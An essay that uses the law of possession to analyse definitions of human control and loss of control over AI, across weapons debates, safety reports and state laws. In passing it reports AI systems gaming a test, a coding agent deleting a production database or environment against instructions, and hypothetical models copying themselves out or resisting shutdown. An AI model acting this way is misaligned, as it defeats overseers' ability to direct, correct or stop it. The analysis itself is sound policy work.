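# Defining human control of AI: what the law of possession suggests

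## Possession in the courts and control of AI

Possession is the legal relation between a person and a thing that the person controls. It differs from ownership, since someone who lends out a bicycle still owns it while the borrower possesses it. Courts have argued about possession for centuries because the hard cases rarely involve a thing in somebody's hand. When police find drugs in a flat with four tenants, or a gun in a parked car, a court has to decide who, if anyone, controlled the drugs or the gun. Judges have developed tests for control of a thing that is out of reach, that several people could reach, or that nobody can recover.

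People who write rules for artificial intelligence have a similar problem. They want humans to keep control of AI systems, so they have to say what counts as control. One common phrase, "meaningful human control", is a standard for how much human influence over an AI system is enough. It comes from the debate about weapons that select and attack targets on their own, and governments and scholars still dispute what it requires. Another common phrase, "loss of control", refers to a situation in which people can no longer direct, change or stop an AI system. Definitions differ on whether this includes a loss that people later reverse.

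A regulator cannot enforce either phrase as it stands. An inspector must be able to establish from records or a drill whether control existed, and a company must be able to work out beforehand what the inspector will look for. Treaties make this harder, because two governments can sign the same sentence and mean different things by it.

### Why possession is separate from ownership

Oliver Wendell Holmes Jr., later a justice of the US Supreme Court, asked why the law should protect a possessor who is not the owner in *Possession*, a lecture in his book *The Common Law* (1881). German jurists who followed Kant had answered that a person who takes a thing for their own extends their will over it, and that the will deserves respect. Holmes thought this did not fit English law, which gave the same remedies to people who were only looking after a thing for somebody else. He argued instead that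 people, like dogs, fight to keep what they hold, and that courts should satisfy that instinct in an orderly way rather than leave people to themselves. He cited a case about goods a man acquired after his bankruptcy, in which the court feared that without a remedy against strangers everyone would "scramble for the possession of them".

Courts can protect possession even when the possessor knows the thing is stolen. In July 1996 police in Derby seized a Ford Escort from Jason Costello. Someone had ground off the engine number and welded in a new identification number, and the trial judge found that the car was stolen and that Costello knew it. But nobody could identify the true owner, and the police's statutory power to keep the car ran out the following January. In *Costello v Derbyshire Constabulary*, Lightman (2001) held for the Court of Appeal that possession by itself gives a title,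 however the possessor got the thing, and that only a better title defeats it. Costello won because the police had no better title.

It is not obvious why the law should still protect possession as well as ownership in a world of registers and databases. Merrill (2015), in *Ownership and Possession*, calls this double protection one of the enduring mysteries of property law. His answer, in a longer abstract of the paper, is that strangers cannot look up the title to every object they come across, and possession shows them that somebody has already claimed it.

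The distinction between ownership and possession is useful for defining control of AI. A company may own a model outright, or hold a valid licence to use one, and still have nobody on site overnight who could stop it. Title documents will not settle whether anyone could, just as they did not settle who possessed the Escort.

### Actual, constructive and joint possession

*Possession* (2009), an instruction that Massachusetts judges give to juries, defines actual, constructive and joint possession. Actual possession is direct physical control, such as you have over whatever is in your pocket or purse. Constructive possession is control without physical custody, and the instruction's example is the contents of your bureau drawer at home while you are somewhere else. To find constructive possession, the jury must find that the person knew of the object, was able to control it (directly or through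 another person) and intended to control it. Joint possession means that two or more people possess one thing at the same time. Two friends who buy a tent together and keep it in a shed that both can open would jointly possess it.

Joint possession can overlap with either of the other kinds, since people can share a thing in their hands or one miles away. The Massachusetts instruction also tells jurors that being near an object is not possession, even if the person knows it is there.

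It is unclear how much the labels matter. Federal courts in the western United States use a much shorter text, the Ninth Circuit's *Possession—Defined* (2017). Under it, a person possesses something if they know of its presence and either have physical control of it or have the power and intention to control it. More than one person can meet that test at once. The drafting committee saw no need to distinguish the kinds of possession any further. This is encouraging for a comparison with AI, because one can look separately for knowledge, power and intention in a control room, while it is much less clear what to look for as evidence of "constructive possession of a model".

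### An ambiguous word

The US Supreme Court complained about the vocabulary of possession more than a century ago, in *National Safe Deposit Co. v. Stead* (1914). An Illinois inheritance tax law sealed a dead person's safe deposit box for at least ten days and made the deposit company hold back enough of the contents to pay the tax. The company, which had rented out 9,702 boxes, objected that it did not possess the contents and so could not owe this duty. Each box needed two keys or two combinations to open, and the renter held one and the company the other. The company also said it did not know who owned the securities inside.

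Justice Lamar wrote for the court that there is "no word more ambiguous in its meaning than possession". He added that lawyers use it for both actual and constructive possession, and that it is often hard to say where one ends and the other begins. The company might be holding the goods for the renter, guarding a box that the renter possessed, or acting like the landlord of an office building who keeps the key to the front door. The court did not need to choose among these descriptions. The renter was certainly not in actual possession, since he could not enter the vault or open the box alone. The company had enough control to be liable if it let the wrong person take the contents, so the state could put the duty on it.

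The court's approach seems worth copying. It did not settle what the term meant, but relied on a fact that anyone could check, that no box opened unless the company used its key. A rule for AI could likewise attach a duty to whoever holds the credentials a system needs to run, without deciding who "controls" it in some broader sense.

Lord Diplock took a different approach sixty years later, in a drugs case from Jamaica. Police found a van on an airstrip with its engine running and a man named Brooks in the driver's seat. Brooks ran, and they caught him. The van held about 19 sacks of ganja (cannabis) in the back, which he could neither see nor reach from the cab. He said that a man called Reid employed him to drive the van to Brown's Town. Jamaica's Court of Appeal quashed his conviction because it thought he had only custody of the load, which fell short of possession. The Privy Council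 in London, the final court of appeal for Jamaica, restored the conviction.

In *Director of Public Prosecutions v Brooks* (1974), Diplock follows ordinary usage in defining possession as having something, to one's own knowledge, "physically in one's custody or under one's physical control". McDonald-Bishop (2015) sets out the rest of his reasoning in *Courtney Thompson v R*, a later Jamaican judgment. The Court of Appeal had wrongly applied to a drugs statute the technical doctrines that settle the rights of owners and custodians against each other. The prosecution had to prove that the accused had custody or control of the drug and knew both that he had the thing and that it was ganja.

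Diplock could be this brief because he was reading one statute with one aim. More broadly, *Possessing Intangibles* (Marinotti, 2022) reports no consensus on the meaning, application or purpose of possession in property law. The cases offer a set of elements that judges combine differently depending on their purpose in using the word, so they contain no finished definition to put into an AI standard.

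### Control for blame and control for safety

That dependence on purpose is the main reason for caution. A criminal court decides whether a person had enough control over a thing to deserve blame, while the test in a safety rule is whether someone has enough control to prevent harm.

Criminal courts widened their test for possession because people who deal in drugs and illegal guns learn not to hold them. The US Office of Justice Programs notes in *Just Whose Gun Is It Anyway* that they often keep contraband at a distance to avoid detection and liability. An opinion in the Michigan case *People v. Konrad* describes constructive possession as a doctrine that broadens possession crimes to cover cases where nobody can prove physical control directly, and to reach "drug kingpins" who have others handle the goods. In *Henderson v. United States*, Kagan (2015) quoted an earlier judgment in saying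 that the doctrine lets the law get "beyond puppets to puppeteers".

The later Jamaican case shows how little control can be enough for possession. Police stopped Courtney Thompson while he was driving a tow truck carrying a locked car with 542 pounds of ganja inside. They found no key to the car on him, and his lawyer argued that he could not have controlled what he could not reach. As McDonald-Bishop recounts, the magistrate thought the missing key made no difference, and the appeal against conviction failed. If Thompson knew what he was hauling, that looks like a fair result. But the finding that he had "complete control" of the vehicle and its contents would have been dangerously misleading if the question had been whether he could deal with a fire inside the car.

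A wide test of control also leads to opposite errors under the two kinds of rule. Where the law forbids people to have a thing, a wide test catches more of them, and a mistake harms the defendant. If a rule instead requires people to have control of a machine, the test lets more arrangements pass, and a mistake harms whoever is standing in front of the machine.

A wide test of possession can also serve prevention. In *Sullivan v Earl of Caithness* (1976), an English case, a man lived in Oxfordshire but stored his guns at his mother's property in Surrey, where they were more secure. The magistrates held that he did not possess them in Oxfordshire. The higher court disagreed, because firearms licensing is meant to regulate people who have guns at their command as well as people who keep them at home. The wide reading helped licensing prevent harm by bringing more people under a duty. The Illinois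 deposit company is a similar case. A wide test may therefore suit an AI rule that decides who must register, report or answer for a system, but it is a poor way to certify that the system is under control.

### A freight company at night

An invented case illustrates the difference. A developer hosts an AI model on its own servers, and a freight company deploys the model as an agent, meaning that it takes actions as well as answering questions. The model dispatches lorries and orders fuel and parts. One duty operator watches a screen through the night and can stop the model.

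On a test of knowledge, ability and intent, the developer, the company and the operator could each be said to control the agent. The developer can shut off access to the model, the company decides what the agent is for, and the operator has the stop button. A court could use these facts to assign blame after an accident, but they do not ensure that anyone will act in time. The developer may assume that the operator is watching, while the operator assumes that the developer would have caught anything serious. If the agent sends out a lorry every two minutes and the operator needs ten minutes to notice a fault, about five lorries will be on the road before anyone presses the button.

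Part of the trouble is that the word "power" is ambiguous, as judges have also noticed. *"Actual" and "Constructive" Possession in Alaska* (Flanders, 2019) discusses an example from Judge David Mannheimer of the Alaska Court of Appeals, in which children know there is beer in the family refrigerator and can reach it. If power means physical ability, they possess the beer, which Mannheimer thought absurd. The children have no right or authority over it. The duty operator may be in the opposite position, with full authority to stop the agent but no real ability to do so before the damage is done. The freight company would therefore satisfy a rule that required only authority.

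The comparison is only an analogy, because the law of possession does not decide who controls an AI system. If one of the lorries hit somebody, a court would not begin by asking who possessed the agent. Many commentators also confine possession to tangible objects, a limit that Marinotti rejects. The analogy is weaker still because the sacks in Brooks's van lay still, while an agent can go on acting as people decide what to do about it. Holmes remarked that the degree of power over the object itself seldom comes into question except with living and wild things. In one of his examples, a net had almost enclosed a shoal of fish, leaving a gap of seven fathoms (about 13 metres) where boats waited to frighten the fish back. A stranger rowed in through the gap and took fish, and the English court held that the fishermen had not yet had possession. An agent that goes on acting looks more like the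 fish than the sacks, but most of the case law concerns objects that stay where they are put.

Even so, changing one fact of the freight case at a time tests each ingredient of control separately. The operator might not know what the agent has ordered. She might be at home with a phone, or need a colleague's agreement to stop anything. Or someone might have copied the model to a server that neither the company nor the developer can reach.

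## How human control and its loss are defined for AI

Two groups, working mostly separately, have tried to define human control of AI. Campaigners, lawyers and philosophers have argued since 2013 over "meaningful human control" of weapons. More recently, researchers and legislators who worry about general-purpose AI have tried to define "loss of control". Loss of control differs from the absence of meaningful human control, though it would be natural to equate them. Nobody can call back an artillery shell once it is fired, yet most people would accept that the gun crew had control of the shot. A scheduling program that nobody has looked at for a year is hardly under meaningful control, though anyone with the password could switch it off in a minute.

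### Control as a condition on the person who fires

Article 36, a British group that campaigns on weapons law, brought the phrase "meaningful human control" into the debate about autonomous weapons in April 2013 with *Killer Robots*, a paper on UK policy. British ministers had promised that weapons would always stay under human control, and the group objected that this did not specify what the humans would do. It called for meaningful human control over each individual attack. The unit matters because an officer who approves a patrol in the morning and leaves the weapon to pick its own targets until dusk has some control over the patrol but very little over any single attack.

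In a second paper that November, the group broke the idea into parts. Operators and planners need enough information about the target, its surroundings and the weapon's effects. A person has to take a positive action to start the attack, and the people who decide have to answer for the result. In a 2016 briefing for Article 36, Heather Roff and Richard Moyes explained that the word "meaningful" is meant to exclude an arrangement in which someone presses "fire" whenever a computer prompts them, without understanding the situation. People broadly reject a machine that applies force with no human control at all, and Roff and Moyes argued that they should reject this arrangement too.

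Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre, two American defence analysts, started from weapons that armies already use in *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems* (2015). Soldiers have long fired at targets they cannot see, so a standard that demanded a continuous view of the target would outlaw much of what is now in service. They proposed three conditions:

- The operators make informed, conscious decisions about using the weapon.
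- They have enough information to be sure that the action is lawful, given what they know about the target, the weapon and the context.
- The makers have designed and tested the weapon, and the operators have trained on it, so that people can control its use effectively.

An inspector could check some of this on paper, since test reports and training records either exist or do not. "Enough information" is much harder to check, because it has no set threshold and an operator's state of mind at the moment of firing leaves few traces. The conditions concern the decision to launch, and none requires anyone to be able to recall the weapon afterward. Constructive possession is nearly the reverse, since it depends on whether the person can still get at the object.

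### Tracking and tracing

*Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), by Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven, philosophers at Delft University of Technology, moved the test of control away from the operator. It drew on John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory of moral responsibility, which holds that a person controls an action if the mechanism behind it responds to reasons and is the person's own, even if the person could not have done otherwise. The paper let the mechanism include machines and organisations as well as a human mind, and set two conditions for meaningful human control.

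The *tracking* condition requires a system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts of its surroundings. The *tracing* condition requires that the system's actions be traceable to at least one person in the chain of design and use. That person must understand what the system can do and that others may rightly hold them responsible for what it does.

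Suppose the freight company's managers want cheap deliveries but also want lorries to stay away from a primary school when the children are leaving. Their agent plans routes on fuel and time alone. At half past three it sends a lorry past the school gates, and the operator lets it go because the route looks normal on her screen. However much authority she had, the system fails the tracking condition, because the managers' concern about the school made no difference to the route. One can test this by changing the facts. If the agent picks the same road when the school moves its closing time or shuts for the summer, its choice does not depend on whether children are leaving.

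If the company gets a better agent, which does avoid the school, and sends the operator home, tracking succeeds with nobody watching. Tracing may still fail, because each person involved has only part of what it requires. The engineer who knows how the agent weighs safety against time doesn't know that anyone uses it near schools. The manager who signed the contract thinks it only suggests routes. The operator's job description makes her responsible for the agent, but she has had only an hour of training.

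This account explains well why somebody with a stop button can lack control. But it is unclear whose reasons count when residents, customers and shareholders want different things, and an inspector could not list all the reasons a system ought to respond to. Oddly, a machine that responded perfectly to human reasons, with a well-informed person answerable for it, would also seem to meet both conditions even if nobody could turn it off. Most people who write about loss of control would deny that such a machine is under human control. I think this disagreement is about more than words, because the answer determines whether a standard should test how a system behaves or whether people can stop it.

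In *Meaningful human control: actionable properties for AI system development* (2022), Luciano Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues tried to turn tracking and tracing into something engineers could build. They propose four properties and apply them to automated cars and software that screens job applicants. First, the designers should state in which morally sensitive situations the system may operate. Second, the people and the AI should have compatible pictures of the task and of each other. Third, a person's responsibility should match their ability and authority to control the system. Fourth, explicit links should connect what the AI does to the actions of people who are aware of their responsibility.

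Two of these properties look fairly easy to check. If the freight company has written down the roads and hours in which its agent may work, auditors can use the logs to check whether the agent kept to them. They can also use logs to link a dispatch to the person who authorised it. The match between responsibility and ability addresses the case of the duty operator, who had all the authority but too little time. However, none of the four properties has a set threshold for passing, so two honest auditors could disagree about whether a match was close enough.

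Daniele Amoroso and Guglielmo Tamburrini doubt that a single formula can work for every weapon. In *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems* (2021), they use the roboticist Noel Sharkey's five levels of human control. At the highest level, a person deliberates about the target before starting an attack. At the next three, the person chooses from a list of targets that a program supplies, approves a target that the program has picked, or has a limited time to veto the program's choice. At the lowest level, the program attacks without any human involvement. Amoroso and Tamburrini propose rules that would set the required level according to the features of a weapon and its use. The default would be a high level, but states could agree on exceptions, for example for purely defensive systems that shoot down incoming missiles, where a veto might be enough.

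This differentiated approach is probably the easiest of the weapons proposals to inspect, because an outsider can see whether a control panel has an approval step or only a veto. However, the ladder does not specify how long an operator must have to use the veto, and two seconds gives the operator less control than two minutes.

### Whether to keep the term vague

Some people think that a precise definition would be a mistake. The American law professor Rebecca Crootof observed in *A Meaningful Floor for "Meaningful Human Control"* (2016) that "meaningful human control" attracted wide support partly because it was imprecise. Governments that would never agree on a list of conditions could agree that humans should keep meaningful control, and then continue their talks. A loose standard also stays useful for longer than a list written for the weapons of one decade. The law has many such standards,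 including "reasonable care", and courts still use *possession* even though judges have often complained that it is ambiguous.

The comparison with possession also suggests a problem with this argument. Judges can work with a vague word because they keep deciding cases and publishing their reasons, so a lawyer can look up what happened to the man with the van or the company with the deposit boxes. No court has built up case law on meaningful human control, so if two governments understood the phrase differently, nobody would have the authority to say which was right. Crootof herself worried that states might interpret it in ways that weakened existing humanitarian law, so she wanted a minimum standard for what it could mean.

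Replacing "control" with another noun does not help much. Since 2012, the US Department of Defense has required "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which is just as open to interpretation, and the CCW expert group has its own working language. Vague wording seems defensible for starting a negotiation, but it is of little use to an inspector.

### Definitions of loss of control

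The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the evidence led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, covers scenarios in which general-purpose AI systems operate "outside of anyone's control" and regaining control would be "extremely costly or impossible". The 2025 edition instead referred to there being "no clear path to regaining control". Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the AI testing organisation Apollo Research, pointed out that this earlier wording left open whether a difficult and expensive recovery counted as a loss of control. Under the new wording it does, though the report gives no figure for "extremely costly".

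The 2026 edition concentrates on active loss of control, in which AI systems undermine the people overseeing them. It separately treats passive loss of control, in which people rely on AI so heavily that they stop supervising it. The definition appears to fit both. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) adopts the same wording but counts overdependence as a form of loss of control. It also uses the definition to distinguish between cases where recovery is extremely costly, which call for a response plan, and cases where it is impossible, for which only work done beforehand is useful.

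The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice gives companies a way to meet their duties under the EU AI Act, which separately requires human oversight of high-risk systems (Article 14). The Code's chairs call it voluntary in a statement republished by the Future of Life Institute. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) quotes the Code on the risk of humans "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model".

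The "or" in that sentence can be read two ways. If a patient has lost the ability to walk or talk, we would normally assume that both are gone. Stix and colleagues read the Code the other way, so that people who cannot reliably direct a model have lost control of it even if they could shut it down at once. On that reading, loss of control already happens, and their examples are a system that cheats to get a high score on a test and a coding system that wiped a company's production database after explicit instructions to change nothing. Neither would have counted as loss of control under the Safety Report's 2025 wording.

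On 29 September 2025, California enacted a law on the most powerful AI models, and Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced a bill in Congress that takes a different approach.

California's *SB 53* (2025) mentions losing control of a model in two clauses and defines control in neither. One clause makes "loss of control of a frontier model causing death or bodily injury" a critical safety incident, which a developer must report to the state within 15 days. (A frontier model is one trained with more than 10^26 computing operations.) The other is part of the definition of catastrophic risk, which is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to over a billion dollars of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model doing one of a few listed things, including "evading the control of its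 frontier developer or user."

New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* repeats both clauses and sets a 72-hour reporting deadline. The governor signed the final amendments on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, and the law takes effect on 1 January 2027. Gluck's *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act* describes the two states' definitions of catastrophic risk and critical safety incident as identical.

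The shared phrase is of limited use because nobody has defined it. "Evading" suggests that the model does something, but a company could also lose control of a model by losing its own credentials. "Developer or user" is hard to apply when the two want different things. If a criminal removes a model's safeguards, the criminal may have full control of it while the developer has none, and it is unclear whether the model has evaded anyone. Both states' loss-of-control clauses also require an injury. Neither would apply if a model copied itself to an outside server and remained there for a month without hurting anyone, although another clause on models that deceive their developers might.

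From January 2027, California's Department of Technology must report every year on whether to update three of the law's definitions, and must consider whether parties other than the developer can verify them. But those three definitions only determine which models and companies the law covers, and loss of control is not among them. New York's regulators may have more freedom to update definitions, since Gluck notes that the RAISE Act gives them direct power to make rules.

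The Hawley-Blumenthal bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (U.S. Congress, 2025), would set up a testing programme at the Department of Energy. Congress had not passed it by February 2026. Stix and colleagues quote its definition of a loss-of-control scenario, which lists seven kinds of behaviour. A system meets the definition if, for example, it acts contrary to its instructions, works beyond its intended scope, departs from rules set by its designers or operators, or subverts a shutdown mechanism. The last item covers any system that "otherwise behaves in an unpredictable manner so as to be harmful to humanity".

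Two research institutes offer intermediate definitions. RAND's, again as Stix and colleagues quote it, covers situations in which "human oversight fails to adequately constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI", with unintended and potentially catastrophic consequences. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* defines loss of control as a system diverging so far from authorised constraints that the human operator can no longer prevent, constrain or revert unwanted outcomes. Of the loss-of-control definitions here, only this one depends on what one identifiable person can do, so it is the closest to how a court would approach possession.

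| Who must have control | Over what | When | Is harm required? | Must recovery be impossible? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Article 36: operators and attack planners | Each individual attack | Before and at the start of the attack | No | Not addressed |
| Horowitz and Scharre: trained operators | Use of the weapon | At the decision to use it, after design and testing | No | Not addressed |
| Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven: at least one person in the chain of design and use | Behaviour of the whole system | From design through use | No | Not addressed |
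| *International AI Safety Report 2026*: "anyone" | One or more general-purpose AI systems | Not stated | No, though it concentrates on severe cases | Impossible or extremely costly |
| EU Code of Practice: "humans" | A model | Not stated | No | No |
| California and New York, "loss of control": not stated | A frontier model | Not stated | Yes, death or bodily injury | No |
| California and New York, "evading the control": developer or user | A frontier model | During a single incident | A risk of mass casualties or huge property damage | No |
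| Hawley-Blumenthal bill: designers or operators | An AI system | Not stated | Only for the last item, on the natural reading | No |
| RAND: whoever provides "human oversight" | An autonomous, general-purpose AI | Not stated | Unintended and potentially catastrophic consequences | No |
| Institute for Security and Technology: the human operator | Outcomes outside authorised constraints | Not stated | Unwanted outcomes, which need not be injuries | Only for the operator |

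The timing column is nearly empty for loss of control. None of these definitions sets a period within which people must be able to act, though timing was the problem for the operator who needed ten minutes to act while lorries left every two minutes.

The column on harm reflects a disagreement about what a loss of control is. Barrett and colleagues report that most writers treat it as a hazard, a dangerous state that may lead to damage. Others count it as a harm in itself, because losing control over an AI is psychologically bad for people whatever follows. The two state laws fit neither view, since their loss-of-control clause applies only after someone has died or been injured. This makes an incident easy to identify, but it means the clause can't be used as an early warning.

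The definitions classify the same incident differently. *Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie et al., 2026) describes a coding agent at Amazon's cloud business that was given a routine bug to fix in December 2025. The agent deleted and rebuilt the live production environment, causing a 13-hour outage. Under the Hawley-Blumenthal bill, this looks like a loss of control because the agent went beyond its intended scope. It probably also counts under the EU Code, if failing to direct a model reliably is enough. It does not count under the Safety Report, because people restored the service within a day, or under the state clauses, which would require an injury.

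### Apollo's three degrees

Stix and colleagues looked for a definition that policymakers could act on and found no consensus. Authors disagreed about how capable a system must be. Some required superintelligence, while the computer scientist Stuart Russell required only a "sufficiently capable machine". They also disagreed about whether people lose control or only oversight, and whether people can regain control.

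Definitions of loss of control from other industries did not help to define it for AI. In aviation, the term can mean that an aircraft has left its intended flight path or that a remote pilot can no longer command a drone. In nuclear regulation, it can mean a runaway chain reaction or the loss of a licensed radioactive source, which is close to a loss of possession.

The team then reviewed 130 works for scenarios, keeping passages that explained in causal detail how things would go wrong and that met at least one of four official or consensus definitions. This left 40 scenarios, of which only 12 were concrete enough to estimate the economic damage. From these they derived three degrees of loss of control. *Deviation* causes some harm or inconvenience and is fairly easy to contain. *Bounded loss of control* causes great damage, and containing it is difficult and perhaps very costly, but possible.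 *Strict loss of control* is permanent and has the most severe consequences possible, such as human extinction.

A graph places the 12 scenarios by severity (how many people suffer, and how badly) and persistence (how hard it is to interrupt the harm). The literature rarely gives enough detail to measure persistence, so the researchers used estimated economic damage as a proxy for both. They acknowledge this and argue that the two are close enough for these scenarios. But every point then has to fall on the diagonal, so the graph effectively has one dimension. It cannot show a harmless model that nobody can switch off or a terrible accident that is over in a minute, which are the cases where a second axis would be useful.

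The border between deviation and bounded loss of control is more definite, at about $1.4 billion of damage. Stix and colleagues took it from a 2011 US homeland security assessment, which treated a cyberattack on data as a national-level event if it cost $1 billion or more, and adjusted the figure for inflation. An outsider could roughly check an incident against that number. However, the cheapest of the 12 scenarios costs $30 billion, so none of them counts as deviation, and the border is not based on how AI researchers use the term. Stix and colleagues also warn against treating any of their boundaries as exact.

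### Circular and over-wide definitions

Defining loss of control as a system being "outside of anyone's control" is circular, because it doesn't explain what control is. The state laws are worse, since they don't define control at all. Lord Diplock also left "physical control" unexplained, but he didn't need to explain it because he was deciding a case about a particular van and driver. For AI, there is no comparable set of decided cases to show what people mean by control.

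The Hawley-Blumenthal bill has the opposite problem. Its terms are reasonably concrete but cover far too much. On a literal reading, a translation system that ignores a request for a formal tone has escaped human control, because it has behaved contrary to its instructions. Stix and colleagues fear that loose definitions will lead people to raise false alarms. An AI policy practitioner told Bollinger and colleagues that loss of control covers a "very wide spectrum". Bollinger and colleagues illustrate this range with a chatbot that gets round a guardrail and a superintelligent agent that resists shutdown. A broad definition is tolerable in a bill that specifies what a laboratory should test for, but it would be alarming in a law that let a government shut down data centres.

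Barrett and colleagues suggest using a method from safety engineering to avoid this circularity. The method treats an organisation and its machines as one control structure, and counts control as lost when the system leaves its safety constraints, the limits people have set for it. If the freight company's limit is ten lorries on the road without a manager's approval, the eleventh is a loss of control and will appear in the log. Control can be lost this way even when every component works as its makers intended. The weakness of this definition is that a system may stay within its limits by luck, even though nobody could stop it if it strayed.

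Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) complain in *Reframing AI Loss of Control* that even people who write at length about losing control rarely define control. They define it as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals "that are not a foregone conclusion" and to achieve them reliably. This excludes success by luck and anything that would have happened anyway, such as the sunrise. Because the definition concerns what people want to get done, they can lose control without any AI gaining it. For example, a court overwhelmed by AI-generated fake evidence has lost some control of its work.

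That moves the idea far from possession, which is always a relation to a particular thing. The definition is also very broad, and Chin and colleagues deliberately let whoever sets the goal decide what "plausibly" and "reliably" mean, so a company could meet it by setting itself an easy goal. Their account of what control requires is more useful to an inspector than the definition. People must be able to set and change goals, and the goals of the system's parts must be compatible. People also need a working loop of sensing, deciding and intervening, with enough capacity, including reaction time, to deal with whatever disrupts the plan. An inspector could time that loop in the freight company's control room, from the first bad dispatch to when the lorries stop leaving.

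## Direct control and knowledge of what is held

Judges require more than physical custody even for actual possession, where the thing is in somebody's pocket or on the seat beside them. Lord Diplock's definition in *Director of Public Prosecutions v Brooks* covers only what a person knows they have. An example from Lord Parker, then the Lord Chief Justice of England, shows why. If somebody slips a packet into your shopping basket and you have not "the vaguest notion it was there", you do not possess it until you find it and decide to keep it, even though you were carrying the basket all along.

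The question is harder when people know they have something but are wrong about what it is. An operator supervising an AI agent is often in that position. She can see that forty orders have gone out in the last few minutes, but may have no idea whether they make sense.

### The man with two parcels

The leading English case is *Warner v Metropolitan Police Commissioner* (1968), which went to the House of Lords, then the UK's highest court. In November 1966 a police officer stopped Reginald Warner in his van and found three cases in the back. One held bottles of scent and another a plastic bag of 20,000 amphetamine tablets. Warner first said the cases contained rubbish. He later said that he used to collect scent from a man called Bill at a café, that the proprietor had told him there was a parcel from Bill under the counter, and that he had found two parcels there and assumed both contained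 scent.

The chairman of the trial court told the jury that control of the box was enough for guilt, and that ignorance of the contents could only reduce the sentence. The jury took three minutes to convict, as Lord Reid noted in the House of Lords, and Warner got two years in prison.

Three of the five Law Lords thought that the chairman had got possession wrong. Lord Pearce said that a possessor must know that the thing exists but need not know its qualities. Someone who buys a painting as a Rembrandt, and learns years later from an X-ray that it is a fake, has possessed the painting all along. A person who has heroin tablets but believes they are aspirin possesses heroin, and Pearce thought this was probably true even if the person believed they were sweets. But people do not possess contents that are quite different in kind from what they believed they had. Pearce thought a jury might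 find that scent and tablets were different enough. He admitted that the line between quality and kind was a question of degree and left it to juries.

In his view, holding a closed parcel was strong evidence of possessing whatever was inside. The holder could rebut this if, for example, he was a carrier who had no right to open the parcel and no reason to be suspicious, or an owner who had received it innocently and had no reasonable opportunity to look. This did not help Warner, because the judges thought any properly instructed jury would have convicted him.

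Lord Guest, who disagreed about possession, could not see how a man could possess a parcel without its contents, and called this a "metaphysical distinction". He pointed out that a dealer would be safer with drugs in a box than in plain view. That is a serious objection in a drugs case, but it has less force for an AI system, where nobody gains by treating the box and its contents as the same. An operator can fully control whether a batch of orders goes out while knowing nothing about the orders.

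The judgment did not settle the law. Hansard's *dangerous drugs* (1968) records that two weeks later James Callaghan, the Home Secretary, told Parliament he was setting up a full review of drug possession with the Law Commission. Courts have also required less knowledge for other offences. In *Regina v Steele* (1993), a man was guilty of having a firearm without a certificate because he knew he had a holdall with something in it, although he did not know what.

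Lord Wilberforce gave the best explanation in *Warner* of why the answers vary. The ideal possessor has complete physical control of a thing and knows that it exists, where it is and what it is like. He also intends to keep others away from it, and received it from someone who intended to hand over possession. Real cases usually lack some of these elements, so a court has to decide whether enough are present for the rule it is applying. Wilberforce thought the question was what kind of control, "with what mental element", Parliament had meant to prohibit.

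### Files on a phone

Digital files raise the same problem on a larger scale. In August 2013 police copied the contents of Cyprian Okoro's phone and found thousands of images, including an illegal video of a child and several extreme pornographic videos. Okoro said people had sent him the videos unsolicited on WhatsApp. Some were in a password-protected storage area, and he said he had moved the video of the child there by mistake without watching it.

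In *Cyprian Okoro (No 3) v R* (2018), the Court of Appeal held that to possess such files, a person must be able to access them and must know that they have an image or a group of images. They do not have to know what any particular image shows. Lord Justice Irwin thought that no other rule could work, because a modern device stores so much that nobody could prove its owner knew about all of it. Okoro's phone held more than 13,000 messages when the police first examined it. The court compared him to a man in an earlier case who knew that his bag contained DVDs but said he did not know what was on them.

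A person who is entirely unaware of a file does not possess it. In an earlier case, judges held that the prosecution had to show a man knew about the hidden store on his computer where his browser had automatically saved pictures. Okoro, however, lost because he had accepted that he knew he had received images, and he could have opened them.

The threshold can be this low because Parliament gave the accused defences. Once the prosecution has proved possession, the defendant can still avoid conviction by showing that he had not seen the image and had no cause to suspect what it was, or that somebody sent it without his asking and he did not keep it for an unreasonable time. The law therefore considers what the holder knew about the contents only after possession is proved, and the burden of proof is on him.

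An operator who approves an AI agent's orders would easily pass the *Okoro* test, because she knows that a group of orders exists and can open any of them. Nearly everyone with a login would pass too. The test works reasonably well for deciding who has to explain themselves to a jury, but it would be a very weak test of whether anyone was in control.

*Warner* is more demanding, because it matters whether the contents are of the kind the holder expected. Suppose the freight company's agent labels an item "diesel, weekly" but the item is a payment to a stranger's bank account. The operator who approves it is like a man who thinks he is carrying scent. If the item is diesel, but 20,000 litres when the depot needs 2,000, she is mistaken only about a quality of the order, and on Pearce's reasoning she knew enough. The company would still have diesel it cannot store, and a mistake about quantity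 can do as much damage as a mistake about kind, so a safety rule could not draw the line where Pearce did.

### Choosing not to look

People sometimes suspect the truth and could easily check it, but avoid doing so in order to say that they did not know. Lawyers call this wilful blindness, and criminal courts commonly treat it as knowledge. Lord Pearce applied the idea to Warner's parcel, saying that if Warner suspected something was wrong with it when he received it and did not check at once, the jury should infer that he accepted whatever was in it. Warner's own barrister, William Howard, had similarly argued that a requirement of knowledge would not let many guilty people off, because juries readily infer knowledge when someone has deliberately avoided asking about a suspicious delivery.

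Lord Pearce went beyond wilful blindness to what amounts to a duty to look, since he thought that even a holder with no suspicions should open the parcel at the first opportunity if entitled to. Lord Wilberforce agreed that the circumstances of the delivery mattered, and gave the example of a package that an unknown man hands over at an unusual meeting place with no proper explanation.

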